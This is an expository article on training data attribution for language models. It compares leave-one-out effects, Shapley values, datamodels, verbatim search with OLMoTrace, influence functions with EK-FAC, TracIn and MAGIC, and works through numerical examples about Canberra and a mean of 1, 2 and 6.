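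The quiz made city names more likely after "The capital of", so it is as important as the encyclopaedia entry in explaining why the model output "Canberra" rather than "a". It does not help explain why the model output "Canberra" rather than "Sydney". The travel guide slightly raised the probability of "Canberra" relative to "a" but lowered it relative to "Sydney".

Leaving out the contrast does not get rid of it. For small changes in the logits, the change in the log-probability of an output y is approximately

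$$\Delta \log p(y) \approx \sum_k p_k \,(\Delta z_y - \Delta z_k)$$

where k runs over all candidate tokens. This is an average of the contrasts, weighted by the probability of each alternative. In the example, the encyclopaedia entry scores about 0.053, the quiz 0.015 and the travel guide −0.028. "Sydney" has three times the weight of "a" because it is the likelier rival. A researcher who scores documents by the log-probability of "Canberra" has therefore asked mostly about Sydney, perhaps without intending to. That is a good choice for finding out where the model got the fact, but a poor one for finding out why it responded with the name of a city.

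## What it means for training data to be responsible for an output

The invented logit changes for the encyclopaedia entry, the quiz and the travel guide are each measured relative to a model trained without that document. If the entry added 0.30 to the logit of "Canberra", the logit is 0.30 higher than it would be in a model that had the same training apart from that entry. In most work on data attribution, a document is responsible for an output to the extent that the output would have been different if the developers had trained the model without it.

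*MAGIC* (2025) breaks the comparison into three steps: choosing training data, running a learning algorithm on it to produce a model, and measuring the model's output. Together, these steps make up a function f that takes a set of training documents and returns a number, such as the probability of "Canberra" after a fixed prompt. All the definitions below compare values of f for different sets.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends distinguishing the quantity being estimated from the method used to estimate it. Influence functions, for instance, use gradients to estimate the effect of retraining. Their estimates can differ from the result of actual retraining but still approximate some other meaningful quantity.

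### Two documents that state the same fact

The *leave-one-out effect* of a document i, and the effect of removing a whole group G, are

$$\Delta_i = f(D) - f(D \setminus \{i\}), \qquad \Delta_G = f(D) - f(D \setminus G)$$

where D is the full training set. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, point out that measuring the leave-one-out effect of every example means retraining the model once per example, which is out of the question for a large training set.

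Leave-one-out effects can also miss the influence of documents that contain the same information. Suppose documents A and B state the same fact, and the model answers a question about it correctly with probability 0.9 if at least one of them was in the training set and 0.1 if neither was. Without A, the model still has B, so the leave-one-out effect of A is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the same is true of B. Removing both has an effect of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

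The sum of leave-one-out effects can also be too large. Suppose instead that document A says a town's first mayor built a bridge, document B names that mayor, and the model needs both to name the builder. Each leave-one-out effect is now 0.8, so they add up to 1.6, twice the effect of removing both documents. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) notes the general limitation that leave-one-out scores overlook interactions between training examples.

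The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data, partly with a view to paying the people who supply the data. For every subset S that lacks document i, one computes how much adding i changes f, then takes a weighted average:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

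Here n is the number of documents in D. In the example with the shared fact, we treat the rest of the training set as background, so n = 2. Document A adds 0.8 if B is absent and nothing if B is present, so its value is ½ × (0.8 + 0) = 0.4. Document B also gets 0.4, and the two values add up to the joint effect of 0.8.

Ghorbani and Zou derive the formula, up to a constant factor, from three conditions. A document that never changes f gets zero, two documents that are interchangeable in every subset get the same value, and if a score is the sum of separate scores, a document's value is the sum of its values for those scores. These conditions are reasonable for a fair payment, but the resulting values are less informative about causes. In the bridge example, each document also has a Shapley value of 0.4, so we can't tell from the value whether removing a document would change nothing or ruin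 the answer.

A fourth quantity, the *average effect*, comes from training many models on random subsets of the data and comparing those that had the document with those that did not:

$$\tau_i = \mathbb{E}[f(S) \mid i \in S] - \mathbb{E}[f(S) \mid i \notin S]$$

If each subset S contains a fraction α of a large training set, it includes B with probability about α. Document A helps only when B is absent, so its average effect is 0.8 × (1 − α). This is 0.72 if the subsets contain 10% of the documents, 0.4 if they contain 50%, and 0.08 if they contain 90%.

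| Quantity | Value in the shared-fact example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect of A | 0 | Would a correct answer have been less likely if only A had been missing? |
| Effect of removing A and B | 0.8 | How much less likely would it have been if both had been missing? |
| Shapley value of A | 0.4 | What is A's share of the joint effect, if interchangeable documents get equal shares? |
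| Average effect of A, α = 0.5 | 0.4 | How much does A help, on average, when the training set is a random half of the documents? |

An author who wonders whether her page made any difference to a model should look at the leave-one-out effect, while a developer who has to get the fact out of the model should look at the effect of removing both pages.

None of the four shows which document taught the model the fact in the actual training run. If the training program reached A in the first week and B in the last, A may have changed the parameters a lot and B hardly at all. Zhang and colleagues consider it a limitation that leave-one-out gives duplicates identical scores, and say that methods that follow a training run step by step avoid this. Unequal scores make sense when the aim is to describe what happened in one run. Ghorbani and Zou require interchangeable documents to have equal values,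 which makes sense when the aim is to decide how much to pay for each document.

### Repeated training runs

So far, f has returned a single number for each training set. In practice, training starts from random parameters and takes the documents in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, therefore treated the output as a random variable. They trained many image classifiers on random subsets of a training set and recorded each one's output for a fixed test image. They then fitted a linear function that predicts the output from a list of the examples in the subset:

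$$\hat f(S) = w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

This function is a *datamodel*, and the weight $w_i$ is the score of example i. For subsets that contain half the data, they prove that a plain least-squares fit converges to the average effects defined above, apart from scaling. Their own fits add a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images. They then removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images and retrained. They predicted the effect of each removal by adding up separate scores for the images, and the predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.96. I find it surprising that a sum can predict the outcome of training a neural network so well, and Ilyas and colleagues say they have little justification for why it should. But these tiny models each took 17 seconds to train,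 and nobody is going to repeat the pretraining of Olmo 3 thousands of times.

They also looked for each test image's *data support*, the smallest group of training images whose removal would make classifiers misclassify that image on average. For 20% of the 300 test images they tried, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough. This measure works well when training examples are redundant. In the shared-fact example, if an answer counts as correct when its probability is above one half, the data support is A and B together.

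Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, make the randomness part of the definition. On their account, a training run draws a model from a probability distribution that depends on the training set. The influence of a document is the difference between the distributions of outputs with and without it:

$$\text{DistInf}(i) = \Delta\left(P_D,\ P_{D \setminus \{i\}}\right)$$

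$P_D$ is the distribution of the output over training runs on D. The measure of difference Δ could be the shift in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression problem, removing one training point shifted the mean most, but a different point had the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing that second point shifted the mean only modestly and made the predictions much less consistent from run to run.

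The probability of 0.9 in the shared-fact example has the same ambiguity. Every run might produce a model that gives the right answer nine times out of ten, or nine runs in ten might produce a model that always gives it and the tenth a model that never does. A document could determine which of these happens without changing the mean.

Randomness in training also makes the effect of a single document hard to measure. Earlier researchers found that estimated leave-one-out effects agree poorly with the results of retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute this to noise, not to a flaw in leave-one-out, because removing one document barely changes the distribution of results across training runs. Suppose that removing a document lowers the mean probability of an answer by 0.001, and that the probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Reducing the standard error of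 the difference to half the effect would take 20,000 runs with the document and another 20,000 without it.

However, averaging over runs can hide what happened in a particular run. A user who asks why a chatbot gave an answer is asking about one model, whereas datamodels, as Ilyas and colleagues stress, describe the class of models that a learning algorithm produces. If a document matters in only one run out of ten, the average effect cannot show whether it mattered in the run that produced the user's chatbot. Fixing the random choices would restrict the question to one model, but the answer could then depend on accidents of that run.

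*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* raises a further difficulty for systems whose behaviour affects the data they get later, such as models trained with rewards on answers they generated themselves. Removing one early example can change the later ones, and the paper counts that change as part of the example's effect.

### Checking scores by retraining

Since the exact quantities are so expensive, researchers need a way to check cheap estimates of them. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). A tester draws random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size, and trains a model on each. For each subset, the tester also adds up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the documents in it. The LDS is the rank correlation ρ between the real outputs and these sums:

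$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left(\big[f(S_1), \dots, f(S_m)\big],\ \Big[\sum_{i \in S_1} \tau_i,\ \dots,\ \sum_{i \in S_m} \tau_i\Big]\right)$$

An LDS of 1 means the scores rank the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means they do no better than chance. Testers average the result over many queries. Park and colleagues found 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a stable estimate.

In the shared-fact example, suppose that no other document matters and that the tester uses random halves of a large training set. About a quarter of the subsets contain neither document, a quarter only A, a quarter only B, and a quarter both. The real outputs in these four cases are 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, while the Shapley values add up to 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, which gives an LDS of about 0.82. Giving all the credit to A (0.8 for A, 0 for B) lowers the LDS to 0.58. The leave-one-out effects predict zero for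 every subset, so there is no ranking to compare and the correlation is undefined.

No pair of scores can do better than 0.82 here, because a sum cannot represent the fact that the second document adds nothing. Ranks also don't depend on scale, so scores of 4 and 4 would do just as well as 0.4 and 0.4. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the LDS checks only the effect on the mean. I would still choose the LDS over looking at the top-ranked examples to see whether they seem relevant. Park and colleagues warn that such inspection is subjective and unreliable, since two images can look alike even when one has little effect on how a model handles the other.

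### Searching the training data for the same words

Relying on resemblance is more tempting with text, because a computer can quickly search even a very large training set for matching words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that runs such searches for the OLMo models. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches the full training data, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

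The program first finds the longest stretches of the model's response that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the response, choosing those least likely to occur by chance based on how common their tokens are. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, then merges stretches that overlap and snippets that come from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, using the prompt and response as the query.

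The search is fast because the training data is sorted in advance. The index lists every *suffix* of the training data, meaning the stretch from some position in a text to its end, in dictionary order. To find the longest match that starts at a given word of the response, the program looks up where the text from that word onward would fall in this list. The entry just before or just after that place shares the longest run of opening tokens with it, so the program needs only one lookup per starting position. In tests on responses that averaged 458 tokens, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

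None of these steps uses the model. If a person had typed the same response, OLMoTrace would return the same documents. Its results alone therefore cannot show that a document changed the parameters, or that such a change affected the response.

Liu and colleagues themselves warn, in their limitations section, against interpreting the documents as having a causal effect on the output, or as supporting evidence or citations for it. Elsewhere, though, they say their approach rests on the heuristic that training examples with overlapping wording are likely to be influential. That may well be a good heuristic, but they did not test it by retraining. They measured topical relevance instead, using a language model as the judge, and the top document scored an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

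*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes OLMoTrace, which finds verbatim matches between a model's output and its training data, as enabling "identification and attribution of memorised content". But a verbatim match is weak evidence even of memorisation, since short common phrases appear in many documents. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) investigates the converse possibility that a model can complete a text word for word without having trained on it.

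### Match, support and influence

A document *matches* an output if it contains the same words. It *supports* the output if it gives a reader reason to believe what the output says. It *influences* the output if the output would have been different without it. Take the output "The capital of Australia is Canberra":

- A worksheet with the line "True or false: the capital of Australia is Canberra" matches it but does not support it.
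- A French article about Canberra supports it without matching.
- The quiz on the capitals of other countries does neither, but in the invented figures it raised the logit of "Canberra" by 0.20.
- One of several thousand copies of an encyclopaedia entry matches and supports it, and removing that copy might change nothing.

A string search can establish whether a document matches the output, and a careful reader can judge whether it supports the claim. Only influence depends on the model. An article published after training ended cannot have influenced the output, even if it supports the claim.

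OLMoTrace can help users find training text that supports an output. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool leads the user to web pages with the same words, so the user can judge whether the source is reliable. This is a good way to check a fact, but it does not show why the model stated it. Experiments on language models have found that the passages that support an answer often differ from those that most affect it.

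Some tests of attribution methods blur this distinction too. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tunes a language model on made-up facts, varies the number of documents per fact and can add distractors with similar wording. A method does well if it scores the documents for the relevant fact above all others. The model must have learned the made-up facts from these documents, so the group as a whole has influence. But if several documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may have no effect, and a method that correctly estimated every leave-one-out effect as zero would fail the test.

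### A fact stated in thousands of documents

Many documents state that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If k documents state a fact instead of two, and any one of them is still enough, each document's Shapley value is 0.8/k and its average effect is 0.8 × (1 − α)^(k−1).

| Documents stating the fact | Leave-one-out effect | Effect of removing all | Shapley value | Average effect, α = 0.5 | Average effect, α = 0.1 |
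|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.0008 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The Shapley value and the average effect at α = 0.5 happen to agree for two documents, but with ten documents they differ by a factor of about 50.

Ilyas and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a picture of a plane against a blue sky. If the subsets are large, each contains many similar pictures, so no single picture seems to matter. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out the whole group, which spreads the group's effect over its members. But small subsets are worse for identifying the few examples behind an unusual prediction, so no single choice of α suits every query.

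In practice, one document is rarely enough to teach a model a fact. A correct answer probably becomes more likely as the number of mentions grows, in which case each leave-one-out effect is small rather than zero. The individual scores are still little help in finding where the model got the fact.

*LMD3* (2024) defines the "data attribution hypothesis" as the belief that a specific set of training examples, small compared with the whole training set, is responsible for a given behaviour. The hypothesis can hold even for a well-known fact, because a thousand documents out of three billion is still a small set, but that set is hard to find. In the example, a researcher who found and removed 999 of the 1,000 documents would measure an effect of zero, and might wrongly conclude that the model had learned the fact from something else. To measure influence properly, she first has to find all the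 documents that support the fact, including those in French.

Repetition also distorts payments based on Shapley values. If one publisher posts nine copies of an article that states a fact, and another posts a single document that states the same fact, each of the ten documents has a Shapley value of 0.08. The first publisher would collect 0.72 and the second 0.08, even though the model could have learned the fact from either publisher alone.

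### An output that no document resembles

Suppose a user asks for a limerick about a Canberra bus driver who collects barometers, and the training data contains nothing like it. A search for matching text might return a few stock phrases. No document supports the limerick, because it makes no factual claim. The counterfactual definition still applies, because we can ask how the limerick's probability would have changed if a given document had been left out of the training data.

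Real outputs can come close to this. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B and found little verbatim overlap with the training data. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision. That 1% is less significant if the decision is only a few words long. Even so, the matching text does not explain why the model decided as it did.

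A verbatim search can miss even a close copy. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed identifiers, such as variable names. Each new name interrupts the match. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks, although it did better on passages of 7 tokens.

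For the limerick, the counterfactual definition requires choosing what to measure, a choice that hardly mattered for "Canberra". The probability of the limerick's exact words depends on anything that affects the model's vocabulary, whereas the probability that the model writes a limerick at all probably depends more on the verse in the training data.

The measured effect of leaving out data also depends on what the model would have trained on instead. Leaving out one poem makes no practical difference to the length of training, but leaving out all verse might. The developers could then train on less text or replace the verse with news articles or song lyrics. A model trained on the lyrics might still rhyme, so the measured effect of the verse would be smaller than if news articles had replaced it.

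## How the influence of training data is estimated

Leave-one-out effects, Shapley values and average effects all require training other models for comparison. A language model may have billions of training documents, and a single training run can occupy a large cluster of processors for weeks. Shapley values are even less practical to compute. They require one run for every subset of the training set, according to *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for data attribution, and even 50 documents have about 10¹⁵ subsets.

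Most methods use a derivative. They start from a completed training run and estimate how fast the output would change if one example counted slightly more or less. They then extrapolate from that rate to estimate the effect of removing the example altogether.

### Giving one example slightly more weight

An *influence function* is an estimate of this kind for a model at the minimum of its training loss. It comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. Zhu and Cangelosi set out the derivation. Training chooses the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss J over n examples:

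$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Now add a small extra weight ε to one example z. The minimum moves to

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big[J(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta)\big]$$

Each example already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes z.

The gradient is zero at a minimum, which gives the condition

$$\nabla J(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

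Differentiate this with respect to ε, and set ε to zero. The first term becomes the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of J, times the rate at which the minimum moves. The second becomes the gradient of the example. Solving for the rate gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Let q(θ) be the quantity whose causes we want, such as the loss on "Canberra" after a fixed prompt. By the chain rule, its rate of change is its own gradient times the rate at which the parameters move:

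$$\frac{dq}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\nabla q(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The gradient of the example, on the right, is the direction and strength of its pull on the parameters. At the minimum, the pulls of all the examples cancel out. The inverse Hessian converts an extra pull into a change in the parameters. If the curvature for a parameter is 100, the training loss rises steeply when the parameter moves, so a pull of 1 shifts it by only 0.01. If the curvature is 0.01, the same pull shifts it by 100. The Hessian also includes interactions between parameters, so a pull on one can move another. The query gradient, on the left, measures how much the output depends on each parameter. An example may move some parameters a long way without influencing "Canberra", because that output does not depend on them.

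When q is a loss, a positive result means that extra weight on z would make the model worse at the query, and a negative result means it would make the model better. The signs reverse when q is a log-probability.

### Removing one number from a mean

Suppose the training set consists of the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the model is a single number θ. The loss is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)², so the best fit is the mean, 3. At this fit, the gradient of the loss, θ − z, is −3 for the 6. The second derivative is 1 for every example, so H is 1. The best-fit θ increases at a rate of −1 × (−3) = 3 per unit of extra weight on the 6. Removing the 6 corresponds to ε = −1/3, so the estimated change in θ is −1.

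In fact the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the real change is −1.5. (The leave-one-out effect, as defined earlier, has the opposite sign, because it subtracts the fit without the example from the fit with it.)

| Number removed | Gradient at θ = 3 | Estimated change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +0.67 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.33 | +0.5 |
| 6 | −3 | −1 | −1.5 |

The estimate is too small because removing the 6 also removes its share of the curvature. This shows in the exact formula for the fit:

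$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = 3 + \frac{3\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The influence function keeps the 3ε and ignores the denominator, which is the curvature of the new problem. At ε = −1/3, only two of the three numbers remain, and the curvature falls from 1 to 2/3. The same change in gradient therefore moves the fit further, by −1 divided by 2/3, or −1.5, instead of the −1 that the influence function gives.

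For a mean, the actual change is n/(n − 1) times the estimate. With 1,000 numbers, the gap is 0.1%, but it grows when researchers remove many examples at once, reaching 25% for a fifth of the data. The ranking is still correct because every estimate in the table is too small by the same factor. For neural networks, the ranking may be wrong, because the curvature of the loss varies with the parameters and examples contribute differently to it.

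The query can add further error. Suppose q is the loss on a test value of 5, which is 2 at the original fit. Its gradient there is −2, so the estimated change from removing the 6 is −2 × (−1) = 2. The loss actually rises from 2 to 6.125, an increase of 4.125. Even with the correct shift of −1.5, the estimate would be only 3, because the test loss is curved and the chain rule uses a linear approximation to it.

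### Networks that have not reached a minimum

The derivation requires a unique minimum with positive curvature in every direction. But developers stop training a language model before it reaches any minimum, and its Hessian H may have directions with zero or negative curvature. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the usual remedy of replacing H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, an approximation that treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and never has negative curvature. The program then adds a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction and inverts G + λI. With λ = 0.1, the shift of 100 in the earlier example shrinks to about 9, while the shift of 0.01 hardly changes.

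These changes slightly alter what the result estimates. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that influence functions for neural networks match retraining poorly. They instead treat them as estimates of the *proximal Bregman response function*, which describes roughly how the parameters would change if someone adjusted the trained model to the example's new weight, with a penalty for departing from the old predictions and parameters. Grosse and colleagues expect such a local estimate to miss events like the formation of a complex circuit, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know which data gave a model its mechanisms.

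### Kronecker-factored curvature

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Fortunately the formula needs only the product of the inverse with a vector. A program can compute

$$v = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla q$$

once per query and then take the dot product of v with each example's gradient.

Older methods find v by repeated correction. LiSSA, for instance, starts with the query gradient r₀ and repeats the rule

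$$r_{i} = r_0 + \big(I - \alpha(G + \lambda I)\big)\, r_{i-1}$$

If the curvature including damping is 2, the step size α is 0.25 and r₀ is 1, the values run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approach 2. Multiplying this limit by α gives 0.5, which is correct because 1 divided by 2 is 0.5. For a real network, each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and the program may need thousands of steps.

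The *eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature*, or EK-FAC, exploits the form of the gradient in a single layer. For one token, the gradient for the weight from input i to output j is the product of the activation $a_i$ and the derivative $g_j$ of the loss with respect to that output. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and begins by averaging the two sides of that product on their own:

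$$G_{\text{layer}} = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes gg^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[gg^\top\big] = A \otimes Y$$

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The inverse of A ⊗ Y is the Kronecker product of the inverses of A and Y, so the program has to invert only A and Y. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights and a curvature matrix with 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while A and Y have 16.8 million entries each.

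This shortcut assumes that the inputs and the output derivatives vary independently. Suppose an input is 1 on half of all tokens and 0 on the rest, while an output's derivative is 0 on the first half and 1 on the rest. Each has an average square of 0.5, so the shortcut gives the weight between them a curvature of 0.25. The true value is 0, because the two are never nonzero on the same token. The eigenvalue correction repairs such errors by keeping the directions that A and Y define but measuring the average squared gradient along each of them directly. In the simplest case, where each direction is a single weight, it would give the correct value of 0.

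Before Grosse and colleagues' work, the largest models analyzed with influence functions were vision models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to analyze language models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC's estimates were about as accurate as LiSSA's when judged against the proximal Bregman response function rather than retraining. It also computed v orders of magnitude faster. However, the researchers considered only the parameters of the MLP blocks and could search only a fraction of the pretraining data.

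Calculating a gradient for each candidate passage still took a lot of computation, so Grosse and colleagues used each gradient for dozens of queries. They also tried preselecting passages with TF-IDF, which measures shared words and gives rare words more weight. This saves a lot of computation, but it may exclude a French article about Canberra before its influence is estimated, because the article shares few words with an English query.

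### Shorter gradients

Researchers could reuse the training gradients for later queries if they could store them, but a full gradient has one number for every parameter. *Random projection* shortens it. The program multiplies the gradient γ by a random matrix P with k rows, where k might be a few thousand, and keeps only the k results. Dot products between gradients remain approximately the same:

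$$(P\gamma)\cdot(P\gamma') \approx \gamma\cdot\gamma'$$

For common choices of P, the typical error is about 1/√k times the product of the two gradients' lengths, or 1.6% of that product when k = 4,096. The error does not shrink when the true dot product is small, so it obscures weak influences first. In a large training set, the influence of a single document is usually weak.

TRAK, which Park and colleagues published along with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), uses one random matrix to project the whole gradient to k dimensions. It treats the network as a linear model near its trained parameters, with the projected gradients as inputs. The curvature matrix is then only k × k, which is small enough to invert directly. TRAK also averages over several models or checkpoints, so it needs a gradient for every example at each one.

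The random matrix can be too large. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a matrix with 4,096 rows has 69 billion entries. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how LoGra (low-rank gradient projection) avoids this by projecting the activations and the output derivatives separately, for instance to 64 numbers each, and then multiplying them, so the program never writes out the full gradient. The result still has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, but the two projection matrices together have about half a million entries.

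TrackStar is a projection method for very large training sets. As Quirke and colleagues explain, it combines projection with a curvature estimate based on products of gradients. It also rescales the gradients using a record of their usual size kept by the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Finally, it scales each gradient to length 1, which prevents a few documents with unusually large gradients from ranking first in every list but also removes differences in size. In the example with the mean, the gradients 2, 1 and −3 would become 1, 1 and −1, and the 6 would count no more than the 2. The resulting scores can help find relevant documents, but they no longer predict how much removing a document would change the output.

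*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used TrackStar on documents from Dolma 3, the pretraining data of Olmo 3. The project's website, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara*, has scores for individual documents, computed with gradients from the 7-billion-parameter base model. EK-FAC remains the better choice when a researcher has a few queries and enough compute to use the full gradients.

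### Following the training run

Influence functions ignore the order in which the model encountered its training data. TracIn, a method from 2020, instead adds up what happened when the model trained on the example. One step with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η∇L(z) and so reduces a query loss by about η∇q · ∇L(z). TracIn sums these products over saved checkpoints c:

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{c} \eta_c\, \nabla q(\theta_c)\cdot\nabla L(z, \theta_c)$$

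This method does not assume that training reached a minimum, and it needs no Hessian. However, it requires computing a gradient for every example at every checkpoint, and it ignores how later training alters the change an example causes.

An example with the numbers 1, 2 and 6 shows why that omission matters. Training starts at θ = 0 and takes one step on each number in order, with a learning rate of 0.5, so each step moves θ halfway to the current number. θ goes from 0 to 0.5, then 1.25, then 3.625. The table below gives the contributions when q = θ.

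| Number | Change during its own step | Effect on the final value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 2.375 | 2.375 |

The step on the 1 raised θ by 0.5, but each later step halved that contribution. Skipping the 1 would have lowered the final value by only 0.125, to 3.5. If the order had been 6, 1, 2, skipping the 6 would have lowered the final value by only 0.75. TracIn credits each example with the change during its own step, which describes the run's history reasonably well but poorly predicts what would happen without the example.

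To make that prediction, a method has to follow the change through the remaining steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the formula for ordinary gradient descent. If the program leaves z out of the update at step t, the query changes by approximately

$$\eta_t\, \nabla q(\theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_s H_s)\right] \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

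Here T is the number of steps in the run. Each later step multiplies a small displacement of the parameters by a factor I − ηH. In the example, H is 1 and η is 0.5, so each factor is 0.5. The formula then gives exactly the effects in the right-hand column, with a minus sign because it describes a removal.

A long training run has too many factors to calculate exactly for every example. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. It can therefore describe a model that never reached a minimum or that went through several stages of training. However, it needs several checkpoints and a curvature estimate for each, and its accuracy depends on how much the curvature changed within a segment.

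Developers generally train language models with AdamW rather than ordinary gradient descent. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares and sets a separate step size for each parameter, so an example can also affect later updates through those averages. Deng and colleagues adapted the formula to AdamW. When they trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text, the adapted formula raised the rank correlation between its estimates and the results of retraining from 0.37 to 0.73 at their highest learning rate. For Llama 3.2-1B at the lowest learning rate, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67.

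Even with the right optimizer, the formula is only a first-order estimate, and its errors accumulate over the rest of the run. Larger steps increase each error. For a small image classifier, Deng and colleagues' corrected estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with the results of retraining at a learning rate of 0.00001, but 0.09 at 0.001.

### Differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* drops the remaining approximations of the derivative. It treats the entire training run as one calculation and differentiates the final output with respect to the weight of every example. The program works from the last training step to the first. At each step, it loads the state of the model and optimizer, calculates how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the output, and carries the derivative back to the previous state. It saves only a few states and recomputes the others from them, because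 saving them all would take too much space.

This requires a fixed starting point and a fixed order of examples, so the scores describe one particular model rather than an average over training runs.

In tests that removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC reached an average LDS of 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image classifier, against about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of data) to follow instructions, it reached 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. The score fell in tests that removed 20%, for much the same reason as in the example with the mean. MAGIC computes an exact derivative, but removing a lot of data also changes the curvature. If gradient descent ran to the minimum on 1, 2 and 6, MAGIC would also predict a change of −1 instead of −1.5.

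Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single query on the image classifier, MAGIC was still much faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, but its compute grows in proportion to the number of queries, while theirs hardly grows.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, propose to reduce the computation by processing combinations of queries. A backward pass through training can start from a weighted sum of query gradients instead of a single query's gradient, and it returns the same weighted sum of the queries' scores. If many queries have similar scores, a few well-chosen combinations give most of the information that separate passes would. They add a forward pass for each combination to work out how much of the combined result belongs to each query. They tested the approach on an image classifier and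 a 92-million-parameter language model, and report better results than other methods with the same number of passes.

MAGIC also requires *smooth* training, in which a slight change in an example's weight causes only a slight change in the derivative. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One remedy is to begin the attribution a few hundred steps into training, but then the scores don't cover the data used before that point.

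Over long training runs, the derivative can also grow too large to compute. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *MathaMAGICal* when they trained models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a model with 86 million parameters, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards. Over 30,518 steps, growth at that rate multiplies a number by more than 10⁵⁰, and standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent numbers above about 10³⁸. Almost 45% of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the growth made the scores finite but nearly useless, with an LDS of 0.17 in one run and 0.22 in another. The results were much better when they followed only 100 steps at a time in a 152-million-parameter model, where the LDS ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across four windows.

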